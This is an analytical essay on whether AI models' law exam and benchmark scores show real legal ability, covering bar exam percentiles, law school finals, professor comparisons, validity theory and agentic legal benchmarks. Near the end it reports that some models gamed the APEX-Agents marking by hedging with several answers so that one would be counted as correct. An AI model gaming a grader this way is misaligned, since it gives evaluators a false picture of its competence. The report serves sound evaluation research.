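To compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates, Martínez assumed that the candidates' scores follow a bell curve. He took the mean, 287.6, from NCBE data and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than 62% of first-timers.

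He then left out everyone who scored below 270, about 31% of first-timers. GPT-4 beat all of these and another 31%, who made up 45% of the 69% who passed. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, which is the value in its own table for a score of 300.) The same method gives separate rankings for the two halves of the exam:

| Percentile of GPT-4's score among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
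|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. The bottom row is the fairest comparison with lawyers, but it is only a rough guide to skill because a candidate gains little professionally by scoring well above the pass mark. According to a Reuters report in VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion.

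His criticism of the essay grading is harder to assess. Official graders receive detailed guidelines and first mark 30 practice essays blind until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues reported no formal rubric. Some of them, lawyers with no reported training as bar graders, compared GPT-4's essays with good answers that Maryland publishes without their marks. In this first round of grading, they also knew which essays GPT-4 had written. Independent lawyers later marked blinded samples and gave equal or higher marks, but apparently without a rubric either.

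These faults could change GPT-4's ranking a great deal, but they are much less likely to change whether it passed. If its written score were 9 points too high, its essays would fall to the 24th percentile among first-timers and below the 5th among those who passed. GPT-4 scored 158 points on multiple choice, so at a pass mark of 270 it would have failed only if its written score had been below 112. On Martínez's figures, only about 4% of first-timers score that low.

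When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 averaged 75.6% over 50 runs, almost exactly the original figure. Its score varied with the prompt, from 70.9% when it was only told to answer the question to 79.5% when it was given sample questions and worked answers. Those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates.

### Law school finals

Law school exams also test written answers, and the professor who taught the course can grade them. GPT-4 did poorly on them at first. Martínez cites a 2023 paper by Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues in which it got a B in tax but a C- in criminal law.

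In spring 2025, Blair-Stanek and six colleagues at the University of Maryland's law school gave eight of their final exams to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model set to high reasoning effort. They graded its answers on the same curve as their students'. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that o3 earned three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B. Three semesters earlier, GPT-4-turbo would have received grades between B+ and D. The A+ grades were in constitutional law, property and the legal profession, according to *From C Student to Valedictorian*, a blog post by the software company The Contract Network.

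The professors could explain two of the lower grades. The B was in administrative law, where o3 relied on *Chevron*, a case that had required courts to defer to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled it in 2024, after o3's training data ended. In secured transactions, the law of loans backed by collateral, the professors had left out an important part of o3's instructions. In another course, they supplied 70,000 words of class notes, and o3 did slightly worse with them than without.

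The grading was not fully blind. For the next round, the professors planned to have the registrar paste the AI's answers into the normal exam software and to tell the model to make occasional spelling mistakes, as hurried students do. They would then see whether they could identify the AI's answers.

The professors repeated the experiment in spring 2026 with GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting. The model earned two A+s, five grades of A or A-, and a B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The professors called these results good but far short of superhuman, and suggested that progress on law exams may have levelled off.

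Whether GPT-5.5 did better than o3 depends on whether o3's two explained low grades are counted. If an A+ is worth 4.3 points, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7 and so on, o3 averaged 3.8 and GPT-5.5 averaged 3.9. Without those two grades, o3's average rises to 4.0. Differences this small on eight exams could easily be noise, as the professors acknowledge. The scale also stops at A+, so it can't show improvement on exams where a model already gets that grade, and a curve compares a model only with that year's students.

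### Exams outside the United States

*LEXam* (2025), by Fan and colleagues, is a much larger test. It draws on 340 exams from 116 courses at the University of Zurich, in English and German, and covers Swiss, European and international law. Of its 4,886 questions, 2,841 require long written answers and 2,045 are multiple choice, according to the abstract quoted in The Faculty Lounge's *Another Paper on AI and Law School Performance* (2025).

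*LEXam* assesses the reasoning in an answer as well as its conclusion. This matters in law because a candidate can correctly guess that the tenant wins but give a bad reason. In May 2025, Fan and colleagues concluded that long-form legal reasoning remained a key challenge for language models, even those that use extra computation to work through a question. The Maryland professors published o3's A+s only weeks later. The two findings are compatible, since o3's grades came from a few courses at one American school and *LEXam* covers several legal systems in two languages.

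### Professors judge chatbots against professors

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford Law School, did not use an exam, but it had better blinding than the bar exam and Maryland experiments. Sixteen contract law professors from 14 American law schools wrote questions of the kind that first-year students ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40 of them. Some were about the content of a case or rule, some about how the law applied to invented facts, and others about policy.

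Each professor answered some of the questions. Two Google systems, off-the-shelf Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, also answered them. NotebookLM could consult the textbook that all the professors used. In August 2025 the professors then made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of unlabelled answers, each time picking the one they would rather give a student. When they compared an AI answer with a professor's, they preferred Gemini's 75.9% of the time and NotebookLM's 74.8%. The best professor's answers were preferred in 51% of comparisons with the two systems, and the worst professor's in 3%. All 16 judges preferred the AI answers overall.

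The judges also marked 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of the professors' answers as harmful to a student's learning, though the rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

Polished writing could have swayed the judges. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, the researchers tried to limit this by matching the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure. They also built a statistical model to predict the winner from features such as length, readability and confidence of tone. The AI answers won more often than this model predicted, so those features alone don't explain the result. Judges might still have recognised a chatbot's style from something the researchers didn't measure.

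The conditions also favoured the language models. In *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"*, education blogger Wally Boston notes that the professors had to write short answers, generally without doing research. That is realistic for office hours, but professors might do better with more time and a library. The 16 volunteers came from a pool of 60, with top schools over-represented, and they judged short answers in one first-year subject. Their preference for an answer also doesn't show that it was correct.

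To judge newer models, Salinas and colleagues replaced the professors with another language model, Llama-4 Maverick, after checking that it usually agreed with the professors' majority. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and ChatGPT 5.4 second, and put every AI system above the human average, though the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Salinas and colleagues infer that the gap between the best models and the professors has widened. The AI judge's rankings are weaker evidence than the professors' comparisons, because AI judges tend to favour long answers and models related to themselves.

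### Could the models have memorised the questions?

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. It was a real risk for GPT-4's bar exam, because anyone could buy the multiple-choice questions from an authorised reseller, and state bar websites offered the essay questions free. Katz and colleagues asked OpenAI to check GPT-4's training data for their exam questions, and OpenAI reported that the questions were not in it. Outsiders can't repeat the check without access to that data.

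Martínez points out that GPT-4 has so much text stored in its parameters that it effectively takes a closed-book exam with the book open. This doesn't invalidate the score, since human candidates memorise rules too, but the score overstates how well GPT-4 compares with them.

Some later bar exam scores come from questions that could more easily have ended up in the model's training data by accident. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reported 75.0% for GPT-4o, close to GPT-4's 75.7%, but the two models took different tests, and GPT-4o's used sample questions from a public booklet.

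If o3 made the *Chevron* mistake because its training data ended before the 2024 ruling, that data can't have included exams that professors set in spring 2025. It could still have included similar questions from earlier years.

The Stanford questions were also new, although they may resemble textbook examples. Gemini won 77.2% of the comparisons on questions about cases or statutes and 74.2% on those with invented facts. If it had relied mainly on recall, its win rate would probably have dropped more. But the professors were also working largely from memory, so they may have found the questions with invented facts just as hard.

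*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) describes a set of altered multiple-choice questions in *LEXam*. These can expose a model that has merely learned an answer key. But *LEXam* is public, so developers may have trained later models on it, deliberately or not.

Private tests avoid this problem. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on further training of existing models, uses 608 official bar questions and an unpublished task built with subject experts. The task is to decide whether a passage cited in a court opinion directly supports, indirectly supports or contradicts the opinion's text. GPT-4 scored 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random answers would score about 0.3. This contrasts sharply with its bar exam result. However, the answer key relies on signal words, such as "see" and "contra", which judges may not use consistently.

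The new NextGen Uniform Bar Examination offers another way to test language models. In July 2026, 2,640 people in ten jurisdictions took part in the first sitting, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). NCBE (2026) expects 50 jurisdictions to adopt the exam by July 2028. According to the test-preparation site Open Exam Prep, it lasts nine hours, and each of its three sessions has 40 multiple-choice questions, a performance task and two sets of linked questions. It tests legal knowledge and skills such as advising clients and negotiating, according to National Law Review's *New Bar Exam Reflects Demands of Increasingly Complex Legal Industry*.

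As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published an AI result on the NextGen exam. The exam is scored from 500 to 750, so a model's score won't be directly comparable with GPT-4's 298. To be more informative than the 2023 result, a test would need questions written after the model was trained, and trained graders who mark the model's essays alongside those of real candidates without knowing which are which.

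## Does passing an exam show the same thing about a machine as about a person?

Whether a language model's exam scores show that it can handle legal problems depends on why such exams are a good test of people and whether the same reasons apply to a model.

### What a score is evidence of

Nobody can measure legal reasoning directly, the way they can measure height with a tape. Psychologists call such a quantity a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the one it claims to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it to AI. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should track each other more closely than they track scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If candidates'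 marks in contract law matched their typing speed better than their marks in property law, the exam would be measuring something other than legal ability.

Two hundred questions are enough to predict how a candidate would do on more questions of the same kind. Someone who could answer 75% of all possible multiple-choice bar questions will score between about 69% and 81% on a random 200 of them 95% of the time. This is as true of a machine as of a person, provided that the questions are new to it. But no sampling formula can predict from the score how well either would advise a client. That prediction relies on the examiners' belief that answering the questions and advising clients take the same ability.

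### How good is the exam for people?

Researchers have seldom tested that belief. Shultz and Zedeck, in *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness*, tested it for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which applicants take before law school. They first used interviews, focus groups and questionnaires to identify 26 factors in good lawyering, including analysis and reasoning, writing, listening, negotiation and stress management, and to gather over 700 examples of good and bad performance. About 1,100 graduates of two Californian law schools then took the researchers' tests. The graduates, their supervisors and their colleagues supplied about 4,000 evaluations of the graduates' work.

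The LSAT had a correlation of 0.42 with first-year law school grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It predicted lawyers' ratings on only 8 of the 26 lawyering factors. None of those correlations exceeded 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in ratings, and two were negative. Even for analysis and reasoning, an index combining the LSAT with undergraduate grades had a correlation of only 0.11 with the ratings.

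Law schools had already rejected the weakest applicants, and a narrow range of scores lowers correlations. But the LSAT still predicted first-year grades in this study, so the narrow range is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The ratings were not pure noise either, since a questionnaire about past behaviour correlated with them at 0.38.

Scott, Goggin and colleagues, in *Putting the Bar to the Test*, used the same 26 factors to study the bar exam itself. They wrote to 1,414 lawyers who had taken Nevada's exam between 2014 and early 2020 and joined the state's bar. Of these, 524 took part and named supervisors, peers and judges who could rate them on a scale from 1 to 5. Scott and colleagues compared the ratings with each lawyer's scores at the first attempt, allowing for age, gender, race and time since the exam. The table gives the change in rating that went with a score one standard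 deviation higher, as a percentage of five points:

| Part of the exam | Self | Peers | Supervisors | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole exam | 1% | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| Multiple choice | 2% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Nevada essays | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Performance test | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The largest of these effects is a fifth of a point. The performance test, whose tasks look most like a junior lawyer's work, was no better a predictor than the multiple-choice test. A 2023 article in Nevada Lawyer, the state bar's magazine, concluded that "we have mistakenly placed our reliance on the bar exam".

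That verdict is probably too harsh. The average ratings were above 4, so a fifth of a point means more than it would if raters used the whole scale. Without the adjustments, exam results explained at most 12% of the variation in any group's ratings, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35. The exam exists to keep out people who would practise badly, but everyone in the sample had eventually passed, so the study can't show how those people would have done. In the nearest available comparison, supervisors rated lawyers who passed at the first attempt 5% higher than those who needed more than one.

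An article in The Bar Examiner, the NCBE's magazine, defends licensing exams differently, arguing that they establish whether a candidate can apply legal knowledge now and are not meant to predict a career. Even so, experienced lawyers may do badly on them. Scott and colleagues cite a small study in which 16 practising attorneys, all of them "super lawyers", sat a mock multiple-choice paper. None reached a passing score, but they had little reason to try hard.

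The exam also leaves out much of the job. *Building a Better Bar* (2020), by Deborah Jones Merritt and her colleagues, identifies twelve "building blocks" of minimum competence from 50 focus groups. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman argue in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* that a two-day written exam can't test whether someone can counsel clients, investigate facts, research novel issues or negotiate. The NextGen exam partly addresses this complaint. In a sample task from AccessLex's *Raising the Bar* (2026), candidates receive a supervisor's email, part of a transcript, a procedural rule and a draft complaint, and must find and correct five mistakes in the draft. But the results for Nevada's performance test suggest that realistic tasks don't necessarily predict any better.

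Examiners can leave these things out for human candidates because they can take so much for granted. Every candidate has held conversations, kept appointments and noticed when somebody was upset, and nearly all have spent three years in law school. The exam adds to this evidence. Examiners can't assume the same of a language model, which may have some of these abilities and lack others, and its bar exam score gives little indication of which. The weak results for people mean that the score is less informative than its prestige suggests, even for lawyers, so they don't make a model's pass more impressive.

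### Clever Hans and his questioners

A right answer may also come from a method that the examiner hasn't thought of. In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, read a clock, recognise playing cards and name the composer of a piece of music, tapping out his answers with a hoof. Some observers suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans could answer when the trainer was absent, and an official inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

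The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans failed if he couldn't see the questioner's face or if the questioner didn't know the answer. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that the horse stopped tapping when he saw slight changes in the questioner's expression. Questioners made these movements without meaning to, and Pfungst couldn't suppress his own even when he tried.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a lecture she gave in 2025. The observers had ruled out one rival explanation, a dishonest trainer, and many of them took that as proof of arithmetic. Pfungst's controls worked because each removed a source of the answer that had nothing to do with arithmetic. The equivalent for a language model in a law exam would look like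 this:

| Other source of a right answer | Control | What a competent lawyer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the question | Write new questions after training has ended | Score about the same |
| Wording, or the position of the right option | Reword the question and reorder the options | Give the same answer |
| Resemblance to a familiar story | Change a fact that matters in law | Give a different answer |

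Suppose a seventeen-year-old buys a motorcycle and wants to return it. Under the usual American rule, she can withdraw from the contract. Changing the motorcycle's color in the question should not affect the answer, but changing the buyer's age to twenty-two should reverse it. If the model still answers that she can withdraw, it has matched the question to a familiar type of story without applying the rule.

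Language models have failed controls like these. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* reports a study of 11 models in which reordering the options in a multiple-choice benchmark could change the score. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 190. All the models in the study did substantially worse on problems with such additions.

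The comparison with Hans has limits. He could not do the sums at all without his cues. But a model whose score falls from 90% to 70% when somebody rewords the questions has lost only part of its apparent ability, and the remaining 70% still needs an explanation.

### Methods from animal and infant research

People who study animals and babies have long had to interpret the behaviour of subjects who can't explain themselves, so Mitchell wants AI researchers to borrow their methods. One of her examples starts with a 2007 experiment on infants as young as six months. The infants watched a wooden shape with googly eyes try to climb a hill. One puppet helped it up and another pushed it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer kind behaviour.

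In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top, but only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scene, the infants' choices depended on the bounce rather than the help. When the climber bounced in both scenes, the infants split evenly. The original lead author replied with new experiments in 2015. A much larger study by 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI research has far too little of this kind of exchange, in which researchers keep looking for a more mundane explanation. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she still holds that scientists lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

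Mitchell's group gave o3 and two other reasoning models a set of simple grid puzzles and asked for both the answer and the rule behind it. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the unintended rules relied on the numbers that represented colours in the models' version of the puzzle, which people could not have used because they saw only coloured squares. The models may not have used the rules they stated, but Mitchell reports that those rules almost always fitted the grids they produced.

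A low score can also understate what a model can do. When the same models received the puzzles as images, they sometimes produced the right rule but not the right grid, because they had misjudged its dimensions. Psychologists distinguish competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it in a particular test). *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) calls for experiments that neither overstate nor underplay what AI systems can do. A failed law exam therefore needs as much investigation as a pass. The B that o3 received in administrative law came from outdated information about one case, which is a different problem from being unable to reason about agencies.

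### Human tests assume human mistakes

A model might use no trick and still misunderstand the law in a way that no examiner would think to check. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways, and their errors follow a pattern. A student who thinks that a minor's contract is void, rather than voidable, will wrongly answer every question that depends on the difference. One well-chosen question can expose the mistake, such as whether the adult seller may cancel the sale of the motorcycle and demand it back. He could if the contract were void, but because it is voidable, only the minor may withdraw.

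Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. Let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each of them valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. Write F_h for the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions S for which

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

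If an exam's questions rule out every wrong interpretation of a concept that people hold, a person who answers them all correctly must understand the concept. But if a language model can misinterpret the concept in ways that people don't, it may answer every exam question correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the façades of Potemkin villages.

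To look for it, they tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to recognise examples of the concepts, write examples under set conditions, and edit text so that it did or didn't fit. Even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed 40% of both the writing and the editing tasks. The published failure rate for recognition is 0.55 on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing. Since a guess is right half the time, about 27% of the answers were wrong.

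In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, produced words that didn't rhyme when asked to write in it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme. To measure how common such contradictions were, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept and later, in a separate request, to classify it. The classification contradicted the original request in about 11% of cases overall, but the rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini. Some models were therefore inconsistent in how they applied concepts, rather than having one consistent misunderstanding that a good question might have caught.

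The formal argument is sound, but the experiment supports it less well than the failure rates suggest, because it has no human control group. Mancoridis and colleagues instead give examples of errors they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. The models' recognition tasks included posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Plenty of students can recite a definition of the sunk cost fallacy (throwing good money after bad) and then miss it in a stranger's account of a quarrel. If people who know the definition also miss such cases, the definition isn't a keystone, because stating it doesn't show that a person understands the concept.

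Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a further analysis, they required the model to answer some recognition questions correctly, as well as define the concept, before testing it on ten more. This improved the results only modestly. However, ten correct answers in a row is a strict standard, which a model with 90% accuracy would meet only about 35% of the time.

Their definition also doesn't allow for slips. Any wrong answer after a correct keystone counts as a potemkin, so a lawyer who knows the limitation period but miscounts the days would have one too. Telling a slip from a misunderstanding requires repeating the test and examining the pattern of errors, which is Mitchell's distinction between performance and competence again.

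None of the 32 concepts came from law. The closest legal parallel is GPT-4's near-chance score on judging court citations, though the parallel is doubtful. A lawyer with GPT-4's exam marks would be expected to score higher. The models in both studies are also old, and stronger models may not fail at the same rates.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, reach a similar conclusion from testing theory. Comparing two groups by their scores requires measurement invariance:

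$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here X is the set of answers, ξ is the hidden ability, g is the group and F is the distribution of the answers. The equation means that candidates of equal ability have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to. This condition can fail badly in personality tests. Their designers word some items in reverse, so that "agree" raises the score on some items and lowers it on others. A model that gives the same answer to every item will therefore score near the middle of the scale, as many people do, and appear to have an ordinary human personality.

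*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) notes that AI systems have done well on intelligence tests for decades, often beating many people, at times when most experts would have placed those systems well below human intelligence. High scores go with broader reasoning ability in people, but nobody had shown that this was true of the machines.

Sühr and colleagues seem to go too far in wanting researchers to stop using human tests on AI altogether. Without measurement invariance, a score of 298 on the bar exam doesn't mean the same for GPT-4 as for a law graduate. But it may still be a fair guide to how GPT-4 would do on another bar exam, and lawyers who want to use a model for short legal questions have reason to care about that.

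### Do AI researchers check their tests?

Passing an exam often doesn't show the same thing about a machine as about a person. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing material.

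Human exams are convenient, but they are designed to suit people. Bean and colleagues cite the AIME, the mathematics competition in which DeepSeek's model improved so much. Candidates may not use calculators, so the organisers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on such problems is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers. Similarly, few human exams ask the same question in several wordings, because a person who can answer one version can usually answer the others.

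Bean and colleagues advise researchers to define the ability, sample tasks that represent it, keep some questions private, test reworded versions and study the errors. They apply this advice to GSM8K, a popular set of problems, and find it a generally valid test of school mathematics. But models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because the originals had entered their training data. Bean and colleagues also want a clearer account of how "math problems" relate to logical reasoning in general. Their review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies release without peer review. A benchmark may also be good even if its designers never discuss its validity.

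### What more testing can settle

Defenders of language models can fairly reply that no test of behaviour rules out every explanation other than understanding, even for people. A law graduate may have passed by cramming, guessing well or recognising an old question. Employers still rely on her answers, and keep asking her new questions until a lucky pass becomes hard to believe.

The strength of this reply depends on how much the tests differ. Suppose one pass triples the odds that a candidate can reason about law. Four passes multiply the odds by 81, but only if the chance of a false pass is independent from test to test. If the same shortcut works on all four tests, the last three passes add nothing and the odds only triple. One shortcut might work on four old bar papers, but it is much less likely to work across a new exam, a foreign legal system, an unfamiliar grader and a question with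 one decisive fact changed.

By this standard, the evidence from law is now considerably better than it was when GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023. Models have since earned high grades on newly written finals at Maryland, and law professors have preferred their answers in blind comparisons at Stanford. This is some evidence of legal reasoning, but nearly all of it concerns short written answers to questions that someone else has framed. We would learn little about the rest of a lawyer's work from more results like these.

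In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined that programmers store every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. After each new remark, it searches for a conversation that begins with everything said so far, until the hour is up. The machine can discuss anything as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster because it only looks up its replies.

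Nobody could build a machine that stores an answer to every possible question. Even if there were only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible passages of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A model the size of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, can store some passages whole, but it can't store an answer to every new question a professor might invent. If it keeps answering such questions well, it must be using a more compact method that works for many questions. Varied, unseen tests can therefore rule out pure memory for any machine that could exist, but they don't show that the machine uses the same method as a lawyer. It could be using a large collection of rules of thumb that happen to cover the tests, and only tests of a different kind would show where those rules fail.

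The arithmetic doesn't refute Block's point. His machine would pass every test that fits into an hour, so no question asked in that time could expose it. If reasoning like a lawyer means going through a certain kind of process, behaviour alone can't prove that a model does so, and researchers would have to examine how it produces its answers. People usually assume that other people reason as they do because they have similar brains and upbringings, but that assumption doesn't extend to a language model, which lacks both.

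A client may not care how advice is produced if it is good. For the first hour, Block's machine would advise her as well as the people who wrote its conversations. After that, it would have no stored replies left, and she could not have foreseen this from its earlier answers.

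## Can language models do the work of a lawyer?

Language models now earn high marks in law exams. If the claim about evidence is right, they should do much worse at the legal work those exams are meant to test. Researchers and companies have tested models on their own, models in tools that let them search and read files, and people using those tools.

### What an exam leaves out

Suppose a café owner's new roof leaks and ruins her kitchen. Repairs and lost trade come to $100,000. The builder offers her $40,000 to drop the claim, and she asks a lawyer whether to accept.

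Part of the lawyer's job resembles a one-page exam question. She must recognise a claim for breach of contract, see that one clause requires written notice of defects within 30 days, and say what happens if the owner missed the deadline.

But nobody hands the lawyer that page. The owner has never read the clause, so she doesn't mention it. She says she told the builder straight away, meaning by phone, and she remembers texting him a photograph of the ceiling only when the lawyer asks. The lawyer must then find out whether courts in that state accept a text message as written notice, and whether a recent decision has changed the rule.

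The lawyer then has to advise the owner on whether to take the 40,000 offer. Suppose the lawyer puts the chance of winning the full 100,000 at 60%, and a trial would cost 25,000 in fees, which each side in an American case usually pays for itself. A trial is then worth 0.6 × 100,000 − 25,000 = 35,000 on average, less than the offer. At 70% it is worth 45,000, and the owner should refuse. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to know whether the chance is 60% or 70%, which depends on things like how the owner will come across as a witness. The advice also depends on her circumstances. If she will go bankrupt without money by spring, she might sensibly take the 40,000 even with a 75% chance of winning.

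The lawyer may also have to negotiate with the builder's insurer. She signs whatever she files in court, and the judge can fine her if it is wrong.

In Mind Matters' *AI-Lawyers Will Have Fools for Clients*, the economist Gary Smith quotes a lawyer on "how little of my day is like answering a question on the LSAT". For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professionals, 92 of them lawyers, how they spend their time. They reported spending only 47% of it on the core activities of their jobs, and much of the rest on meetings, messages, administration and learning.

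### Legal research with and without tools

Finding the law on text messages is a research task, and *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of this kind of work. It tested 13 models on 413 open questions about American law. The researchers work for Vals AI, a company that tests models. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed the questions, using new sets of facts, and listed the points a correct answer must contain, about nine per question. An answer passed only if it contained every point and its citations passed a check. Vals AI has published just five of the questions, so the models are unlikely to have seen the rest.

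The models could search the web and a database of court opinions, read what they found, and take up to three hours. Claude Opus 4.8 came first, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct, followed by GPT-5.5 with 40.0%. The weakest model scored 12.6%. When Drozdov and colleagues then took the tools away and gave each model a single chance to answer, Opus 4.8 dropped to 8.7% and GPT-5.5 to 6.8%.

Opus 4.8 was the same model in both conditions, so the difference of about 34 points came from being able to look things up and work in several steps. Using tools more often did not by itself lead to better results. Kimi K2.6 used its tools 112 times per question and passed 15.5%, while the stronger Opus 4.8 used them 29 times. The stronger models spent more of their effort reading and checking what they had found.

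GPT-5.5 also earned grades from B+ to A+ on Maryland's law finals in spring 2026. Its 40.0% score therefore seems to support the claim about evidence, since a near-straight-A student turns out to be an unreliable researcher. Some of the contrast comes from the marking, though. Professors give credit for each good point, and by that method GPT-5.5 earned 83.4% of the available marks in Drozdov and colleagues' test. That would earn a student a good grade, but a client whose lawyer covered the same share of the points may lose because of a case the lawyer missed.

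About 41% of the failed answers omitted a point that the attorneys had put in the most important category. Models also did worse on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, some of them in conflict, passing 20.4% of these compared with 29.9% of the others. But a practising lawyer would probably also miss one of nine required points fairly often, so it would be a mistake to compare 42.9% with an assumed human score of 100%.

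Another language model, GPT-5.4, did the marking. In a trial on 341 rubric points, its marks matched the majority of three attorneys 87.4% of the time. The attorneys themselves agreed 83.4% of the time.

### Work from a client's files

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models with professionals on finished pieces of work. Its tasks came from people in 44 occupations, including law, who averaged 14 years' experience. Other experts in each occupation compared unlabelled work by models and humans. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons.

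That result is weak evidence about lawyers in particular, because each occupation supplied only five of the 220 tasks. The prompts also contained the full context, and no task required the model to talk to anyone. A GDPval prompt about the café case would already mention the text message. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they received less context.

Newer models score much higher. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on 213 of the public tasks in a separate run by the company, which sells expert-written training data to AI developers. On an extended version with 132 new tasks, it scored 75.8%. The score may be lower because the new tasks are harder, or because models trained on the old ones.

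Mercor's own test, APEX-Agents, has a separate set of law tasks. Lawyers first spent five to ten days acting out a client project as partners and associates, producing about 160 emails, contracts and other files per project. They then wrote 160 tasks that an agent must complete from those files, and estimated that each would take a professional 2.4 hours. In a sample task from Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents*, the agent must use a claim summary, a ship survey and the law to work out how much two companies could owe under the Oil Pollution Act after an accident at sea. It has to get both figures right to the dollar and conclude that they are equal.

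This is still fairly close to an exam question, since it has one right answer and the files contain everything needed to reach it. But the agent must find the relevant pages among many irrelevant ones, which an exam candidate doesn't have to do.

In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, fully completed 25.9% of the law tasks. By early September GPT-6 Astra had reached 67.9%, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. Mercor has since listed it at 73.4%, but 67.9% is safer to compare with January's figure because it comes from the original version of the test.

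The rise is hard to interpret because developers could have trained on the tasks, which Mercor published in January with reference answers and marking criteria, and because some models learned to hedge. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that in July they found models giving several answers to a question with only one, so that the right answer would be somewhere in the list. Mercor withdrew those models' scores and revised the test to give hedged answers no credit. On the revised version, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 68.6% of tasks across law, banking and consulting. High scores therefore don't depend on hedging, although the revision also made the tasks clearer, which raised scores in general.

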